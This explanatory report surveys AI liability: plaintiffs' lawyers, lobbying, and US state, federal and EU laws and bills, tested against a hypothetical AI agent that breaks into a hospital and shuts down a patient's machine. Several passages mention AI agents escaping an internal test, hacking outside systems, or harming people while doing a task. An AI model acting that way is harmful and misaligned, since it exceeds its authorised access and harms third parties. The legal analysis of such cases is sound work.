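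A jury could make the same mistake about a chatbot. Some of its users would have become ill or killed themselves anyway, and that is hard to remember in front of a grieving family. But jurors in a chatbot case have a record of the conversations, which is better evidence than the vaccine juries had. The parallel with vaccines is closer for a medical chatbot, which may help many people who never appear in court.

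### What plaintiffs' lawyers find out

The best argument for trial lawyers is that they investigate when nobody else does. Brooke Melton died in a car crash in Georgia in 2010. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared the ignition switch in her car with a replacement and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number. The old switch could slip out of position and turn off the engine and airbags. The federal safety agency had twice decided against a formal investigation. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars over the defect, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

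In the 2016 recall study that Ramakrishnan cites, Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that plaintiffs' lawyers had also helped start other recalls. We can't tell from these examples how many defects the regulator would have found by itself a little later. In the Melton case, though, the regulator had an opportunity to investigate, but the lawyer had a reason to do so.

Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, two law professors, argued in 2022 that this information is one of the main benefits of negligence law. To prove fault, a plaintiff has to find out how the company behaved, and customers, journalists and regulators can then use what she finds. Under strict liability, she may not need to investigate the company's behavior, because she doesn't have to prove fault.

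Lawyers who defend companies also take discovery seriously. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, warn that before an AI case reaches trial, the plaintiff will have the company's internal discussions about the design, its test data and early drafts of its safety language. The plaintiff can then tell jurors a simple story about a company that put speed before safety. They compare these cases to the drug and vehicle cases that have produced enormous verdicts.

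The public benefits only if it sees the evidence. A lawyer's duty is to her client, and a client may accept more money in return for silence. R Street argues, with some justification, that confidentiality agreements hide useful information. *Garcia*, for instance, ended in a private settlement. By contrast, when Minnesota settled with cigarette makers, it made them open millions of pages of documents to the public.

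Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor who once clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia, makes a more political defence in *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2019). He argues that somebody has to enforce the rules against fraud and carelessness, and that conservatives should prefer private lawyers to a larger government. Lawyers who earn nothing unless they win have a strong reason to work hard. They also don't depend on an agency budget that Congress can cut, and a company can't offer all of them jobs. In an earlier study of federal class settlements from 2006 and 2007, Fitzpatrick found that lawyers received about 15% of the $33 billion total, a smaller share than their reputation suggests, though the total includes money that class members never claimed.

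Kessler (2026), in the Wall Street Journal column *The Real AI Fear*, says liability is much more effective than regulation at making companies safe. He cites BMW and Mercedes, which had approval in Germany to sell cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road. This year both went back to systems that need an attentive driver. The companies blamed costs, but Kessler is convinced that the real reason was liability, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash in the more automated car.

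If he is right, liability worked where the regulator had already given approval. But R Street could use the same example against liability, since it argues that driverless cars are about ten times safer than human drivers and that the fear of lawsuits will delay them. Whether the retreat by BMW and Mercedes was good depends on how safe their systems were, which we can't learn from a liability rule.

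Free-market conservatives disagree among themselves. City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) argues that the traditional tort system can handle AI well. The magazine's publisher is the Manhattan Institute, where Huber was a fellow for many years.

### Who lobbies over AI liability?

Trial lawyers do their own lobbying, though they may be hard for others to lobby. Their main national group, the American Association for Justice (2026), reported spending $1.48 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of the year. That total covers many issues besides AI, including asbestos and college athletes. The AI items include draft legislation on liability and the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) also lists a draft "CLAIM Act", as well as litigation funding and lawyers' fees, in which the association's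 members have an obvious interest. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan later gave the name CLAIM Act to a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, but it is unclear from the filing whether the two are the same.

Businesses spend far more on lobbying than trial lawyers do. The US Chamber of Commerce spent about $76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all issues, and eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million in 2025 (Sludge, 2026). Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Much of this work had nothing to do with liability.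 In a letter against a Nebraska AI bill, however, the Chamber warned that small businesses fear the cost of lawsuits and of complying with different rules in every state.

The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its rival, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by June 2026. That included $20 million from Anthropic that can be spent only on educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have their own committees for state politics.

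These committees are fighting mainly over regulation, and not all of their donors oppose liability. Joe Lonsdale, who gave to Leading the Future, argued in a September interview that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Marcus criticised the interview for treating liability as a reason not to regulate.

Trial lawyers have more influence than their budget suggests, because many Democrats won't vote for a bill that takes away the right to sue. An example is a bill on driverless cars in the 2017–18 Congress. The association said on a Monday that it could support one section, which preserved claims under state law, but it opposed the bill later that week because of changes elsewhere in the text. The bill never passed. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* describes the association's earlier backing as critical to winning Democratic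 votes.

In 2025 the American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents trial lawyers, fought a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Its chief executive described the campaign in *The House version of the "big, beautiful bill" would block consumer protections* (Lipsen, 2025). She also opposed a provision in the same bill aimed at litigation funding, and Advocate Magazine's *AAJ lobbyists successfully fought tax on litigation funding* (2025) credits the association's lobbyists with defeating a tax on such funding. The Senate also removed the ban on state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1, but 40 state attorneys general and a bipartisan group of more than 250 state lawmakers had objected to the ban too. The vote was so lopsided that it is hard to say any one group decided the outcome.

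### Are trial lawyers and AI safety groups allies?

Trial lawyers and AI safety advocates have both supported the AI LEAD Act. Its supporters include the American Association for Justice and Encode AI, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The list also includes the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which together brought the seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said that strong product liability law makes companies consider safety throughout a product's design, not only after something goes wrong.

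Beyond that, the evidence of an alliance is thin. Encode and three children's and consumer groups wrote to Congress against the ten-year ban on state laws. An unsigned Senate Commerce Committee memo, *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, quotes their letter and warns that victims would lose the power to find out what companies knew. That is one of the trial lawyers' favourite arguments, but it does not prove coordination. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) joined 13 groups in asking Democrats to disavow Leading the Future. It described the groups as working on child safety, disability rights, technology and AI safety, and did not mention trial lawyers.

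There is also little sign of open conflict. Sacks seems to prefer relying on lawsuits alone, but trial lawyers have not asked Congress for that. Sean Domnick, speaking for the association at a Senate forum on AI, asked for both regulation and accountability. In *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity* (Lipsen, 2026), the association's chief executive calls trial lawyers "the last and best defense" for consumers, especially when people can't rely on federal agencies. But good regulators produce evidence that lawyers can use, and she also reports that the association opposed a plan to collect less information about crashes involving automated cars.

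The two groups could still disagree over a compromise. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophes might accept a law that gave developers immunity from ordinary injury suits in exchange for strict testing of their most dangerous models. Under such a law, trial lawyers would lose most of the cases worth bringing, and families like the Raines would lose their claims.

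## Which laws would widen or narrow developers' liability?

Very few laws in force in early December 2026 change what an injured person can recover from a frontier developer. California has taken away one weak defence, and from 9 December the European Union will make it easier for individuals to sue over defective software. Congress has passed nothing on this, but several drafts would make developers pay for harm their AI agents do to strangers, in some cases even if the developer had been careful. The biggest threat to plaintiffs is that Congress might pass a broadly worded law that displaces state law.

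| Law or bill | Who could use it against a developer | Main effect | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIM Act (US) | People harmed by AI agents | Liability even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Third parties | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Individuals and attorneys general | Product liability for AI | Not passed |
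| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Prosecutors and some hacking victims | Liability for poor safeguards against hacking | Not passed |
| AB 316 (California) | Anyone who already has a claim | Bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | The state attorney general | Penalties for breaking transparency rules | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The state attorney general | Similar to SB 53 | Starts in January 2027 |
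| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | Would protect certified developers | Not passed |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Nobody | Would block claims over some catastrophes | Not passed |
| RISE Act (US) | Nobody | Would block some claims when a professional used the AI | Not passed |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Individuals | Strict liability for defective software | Applies from 9 December 2026 |

A good test of these laws is a case where an AI agent doing a routine job for a business shuts down a hospital patient's machine. Under ordinary American law, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless or the agent defective, and the developer and the business can each blame the other. Ben Hayum, a researcher quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), considers it unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing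 to harm and whether users share the responsibility.

### Federal drafts for injured strangers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

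Such a rule would help the patient a great deal, because she would no longer need to find out which tests the developer had skipped or persuade a jury that a careful company would have run them. She would presumably still have to prove that an agent had caused her injury and show whose model it was. The draft would probably do less for a family like the Raines, because Wu describes it as a bill about agents and third parties.

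According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The patient can already sue for negligence because she has a physical injury, so the claim is too pessimistic in her case, but it is closer to the truth for a customer who loses her savings to a sales agent that lied to her.

The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Much would depend on whose intentions count. If a criminal uses a model to rob a bank, the criminal intended the robbery but the developer did not. The patient would have a claim on either reading, because neither the developer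 nor the business intended the agent to enter the hospital's computers.

### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue in federal court. Individuals could sue alone or as a class. Courts could award lawyers' fees as well as damages, which would make small cases more attractive to trial lawyers.

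A plaintiff could win by proving any one of the following, along with the harm it caused:

- The developer was careless in designing the AI system.
- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

The bill would impose strict liability for a dangerous defect, in nearly the same words the American Law Institute used in 1965. A plaintiff who alleged careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not expressly require an alternative for the strict liability claim, and it does not define a defective condition. Courts would have to decide whether to judge a product by consumers' expectations or by some comparison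 with a safer design, a question that now divides the states.

The bill would fill several gaps in ordinary injury law. It covers financial and reputational injury and emotional distress, so the customer who lost her savings could sue. It defines design to include training, testing, auditing and the choice of training data, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer therefore could not argue that nobody designed a behaviour that emerged during training. If a system broke a safety regulation, the court would treat it as defective with respect to the risk the regulation addressed. Obeying the regulation would count in the developer's favour but would not be a complete defence.

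The bill is well suited to the patient's claim because the developer had sold the agent. The court would dismiss the business from the case if the developer was a party and could pay, unless the business had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the business could be liable in the developer's place. These rules would spare the patient some of the argument over who was to blame, though a small business might not be able to pay her either.

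Hugging Face would have a weaker case. The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, but its list of people who may sue includes only individuals and attorneys general. The tests for a defective design also refer to the time of sale or distribution, while OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The definition of a developer includes anyone who builds a system for their own use, so a court might stretch the claim for careless design to cover internal testing. But the text does not make this clear, and it should, because escapes from internal tests are among the accidents that worry developers most.

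Developers could still defend themselves by showing that no safer design was feasible, or that someone else's substantial modification was the only cause of the harm. They would not have to warn about obvious dangers, although a court would presume that a danger was not obvious to a child. They could not use their terms of service to waive liability or choose a more convenient court.

The bill's definition of AI is a more serious problem. It covers software that uses almost any computational method, "whether dynamic or static", to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a payroll spreadsheet could qualify. Ball worries that court rulings will extend AI liability to ordinary software, and this bill would do so by statute.

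### Making developers answer for hacking

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. He said that if a company recklessly makes an agent and it crashes a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this position puts him at odds with much of his party. The other Republicans mostly stressed competition with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

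Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, lists the main clauses of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

1. An agent's operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
2. A developer would be liable in the same ways if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.
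3. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both.

Frontier developers test their models' hacking skills and publish many of the results, so a plaintiff could easily prove that a developer knew its agent could hack. The dispute would mainly be about safeguards. Roll Call describes the standard for developers as reckless design, which would be much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards. Stanciuc's account fits the reasonable-safeguards standard, which seems appropriate for damages but harsh for a criminal law under which, Murphy says, executives might go to prison.

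The existing act lets some victims sue hackers, and it counts the cost of responding to an attack as a loss. That would help Hugging Face, since such costs usually can't be recovered in negligence. But a violation generally requires a person who acted intentionally, and the act expressly bars suits for negligent software design. Congress would have to change that clause to let victims sue over poor safeguards. The patient might need a further change, because the act defines damage and loss mainly in terms of computers and data.

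Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, suggested giving victims a right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by their agents. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected to such attacks. Under that rule, the patient would not have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

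The Hawley-Murphy bill is not law, and news reports differ on whether it has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". An injured person can't sue a company for breaking a moral obligation, though she might show the commitments to a jury as evidence of what the company considered responsible.

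### What could pass in 2027?

Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the next one. Trahan will pursue legislation clarifying that companies can be responsible when their AI systems cause harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. But his administration favours liability over regulation, so he would find it harder to oppose a bill that only clarified who pays for damage caused by an AI agent than one that created a new regulator. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass every year. The chance of a federal liability law in 2027 therefore seems low but real, and a major accident would raise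 it.

### What California and New York have enacted

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. In the patient's case, neither the developer nor the business could escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

AB 316 blocks one defence but leaves others available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer may therefore make almost the same argument as the one it blocks by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The statute also creates no new claim, so the patient must still prove negligence or a defect.

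SB 53, which also took effect in January, is California's main law on frontier AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but the law gives people injured by a model no new right to sue.

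If the developer had broken its published framework, the patient could still use that as evidence of carelessness. She might also rely on negligence per se, but only if the legislature meant to prevent her kind of injury. SB 53 requires the framework to address catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A court might well decide that the legislature did not mean to prevent an injury to one patient. She also couldn't get the developer's incident report through a public records request, because the law exempts such reports. She would have to sue first and ask for it in discovery.

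New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not let injured people sue over violations either.

California nearly adopted a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Courts would have considered how good a developer's safety plan was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' plans. The attorney general could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety or actual harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were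 used for something risky. The bill would not have created a private right to sue, but courts deciding ordinary negligence cases might have borrowed its list of factors, which was more specific than anything in current negligence law.

Legislators elsewhere have proposed going further. Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would treat AI systems as products, and some states have considered making developers and deployers jointly liable, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

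### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The benefit to the public depends on whether meeting those conditions makes accidents less likely.

SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed that the attorney general license independent private organisations to set safety standards and certify models that met them. In an early version, certification was a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage. In a later version, it only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.

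Under the later version, the patient would have to show why a certified agent was still unsafe. That could be reasonable if the certifier had tested whether the agent would break into other people's computers, but it would be unfair if the certifier had tested only whether the agent gave offensive answers. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business, and some might attract customers with easy standards, so the state would have to be willing to revoke their licences.

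Illinois's SB 3444, a bill OpenAI backed, has much weaker conditions, mainly that developers publish safety reports. It would shield them from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if the harm involves a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by the model itself. The protection wouldn't apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

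Oddly, the bill would make it harder to sue over larger accidents. One patient injured by the agent could sue for ordinary negligence, but if it shut down machines in fifty hospitals and injured 100 patients, each would have to prove recklessness. Developers can't pay out more than their assets after a catastrophe, so their incentive to prevent one is already too weak, and the bill would weaken it further. It would also make the executives' public warnings more useful to plaintiffs, because recklessness usually depends on what the company knew.

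Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act (2025) is narrower. It would protect developers only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. PYMNTS reported that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a description of the model and its limits) and key design specifications. The professional would remain responsible for using the tool carefully, and the bill would not protect a developer that had been reckless or had lied about the product.

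This makes some sense for a known weakness that a doctor can check for, but less for a hidden fault. If a diagnostic model misses a cancer because of an error that no careful doctor could have noticed, the doctor is not negligent and the developer is immune, so the client may have no one to sue. The RISE Act would not affect the hospital patient, since the agent that hurt her was not helping a professional treat her.

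### Would federal preemption block ordinary claims?

When Congress displaces state law, whether injury suits survive depends on the statute's exact words. A ban on state "requirements" blocked the claims in *Riegel*, the case about a burst catheter. *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), brought after a boat's propeller struck and killed a woman, involved a federal boating statute that displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety equipment that differed from the federal rules. The Supreme Court read that phrase more narrowly, holding that it did not cover ordinary injury claims, partly because another clause preserved liability under the common law (law made by judges).

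Congress could settle the question with a sentence preserving injury claims, usually called a savings clause. The recent proposals vary.

| Proposal | What it would displace | Would the patient keep her negligence claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The House's ten-year ban (2025) | State limits on AI, including liability rules | Probably |
| Trump America AI Act draft (March 2026) | Certain state AI rules | Probably |
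| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | State laws aimed at AI development, for three years | Probably, but some arguments are at risk |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws | Unclear |

The House's ban on state AI rules, which the Senate removed, exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Negligence law normally does this, so the ban probably would not have blocked most negligence suits, although PYMNTS listed liability among the kinds of state rule it covered. A statute such as AB 316, which applies only to AI, would have been much more vulnerable.

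Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would impose a federal duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would displace certain state AI regulations but would let states adopt stronger protections. The draft's general savings clause may leave a lot of room for state laws that apply to every business, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

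The draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan released with the Republican Jay Obernolte in June, would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence law doesn't target AI, so the patient's claim should survive unless another clause bars it. A developer might still argue that a verdict against it over how it trained the agent amounts to a state rule about AI development. The patient could reduce that risk by focusing on poor monitoring after the agent's release. Many observers expect the draft to fail, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

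*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators' September draft combines a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. A federal duty would help the patient only if she could enforce it herself. If only a regulator could enforce it and the override covered injury claims, she would have less protection than she has now. If the override covered only AI statutes, she would lose little.

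The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 poses a more targeted threat. It recommended that states should not be allowed to penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress enacted that and courts treated damages as a penalty, the victim of a criminal who used a model could lose her claim even if the developer had ignored obvious warning signs. The patient's claim would be safer, because no person used the agent unlawfully.

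For now, the momentum is against preemption. Transformer reported that, as of December, the three leading proposals in Congress, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### The European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. It covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and member countries have until 9 December to write it into national law. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can bring a model under the new ones.

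Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. If the patient lived in Germany, she could sue without proving that the developer was careless. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own costs, and neither could a company in Hugging Face's position.

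She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If she presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. That power is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, because many European courts give plaintiffs nothing like American discovery.

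The court would presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer did not disclose the evidence it had to.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

An agent that breaks into a hospital during a routine job has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way. The court would also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the claimant showed that it was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could rebut these presumptions, but not by showing how careful it had been. In this respect the directive is tougher on developers than Ramakrishnan's basic proposal for malfunctions, under which a jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

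The developer's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it sold the product. This could protect a developer from liability for the unpredictable behaviour that leads Weil to favour strict liability. Each country may abolish the defence, so the same accident could have different legal outcomes in neighbouring countries. A hacker's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes an injured person.

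The directive has gaps. It exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. It would probably not cover an agent that escaped from a test in California and had never been on the European market. It also does not treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's top court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to decide whether to treat it as defective software or as bad information.

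The European Commission also proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including some that product liability does not cover. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

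Victims who fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on national law. If the agent had injured nobody but forced the hospital to spend weeks restoring its systems, a French court could order a developer that was at fault to pay the restoration costs, because French law does not generally exclude purely financial losses. A German court usually would not, unless the attack had damaged the hospital's property or data.
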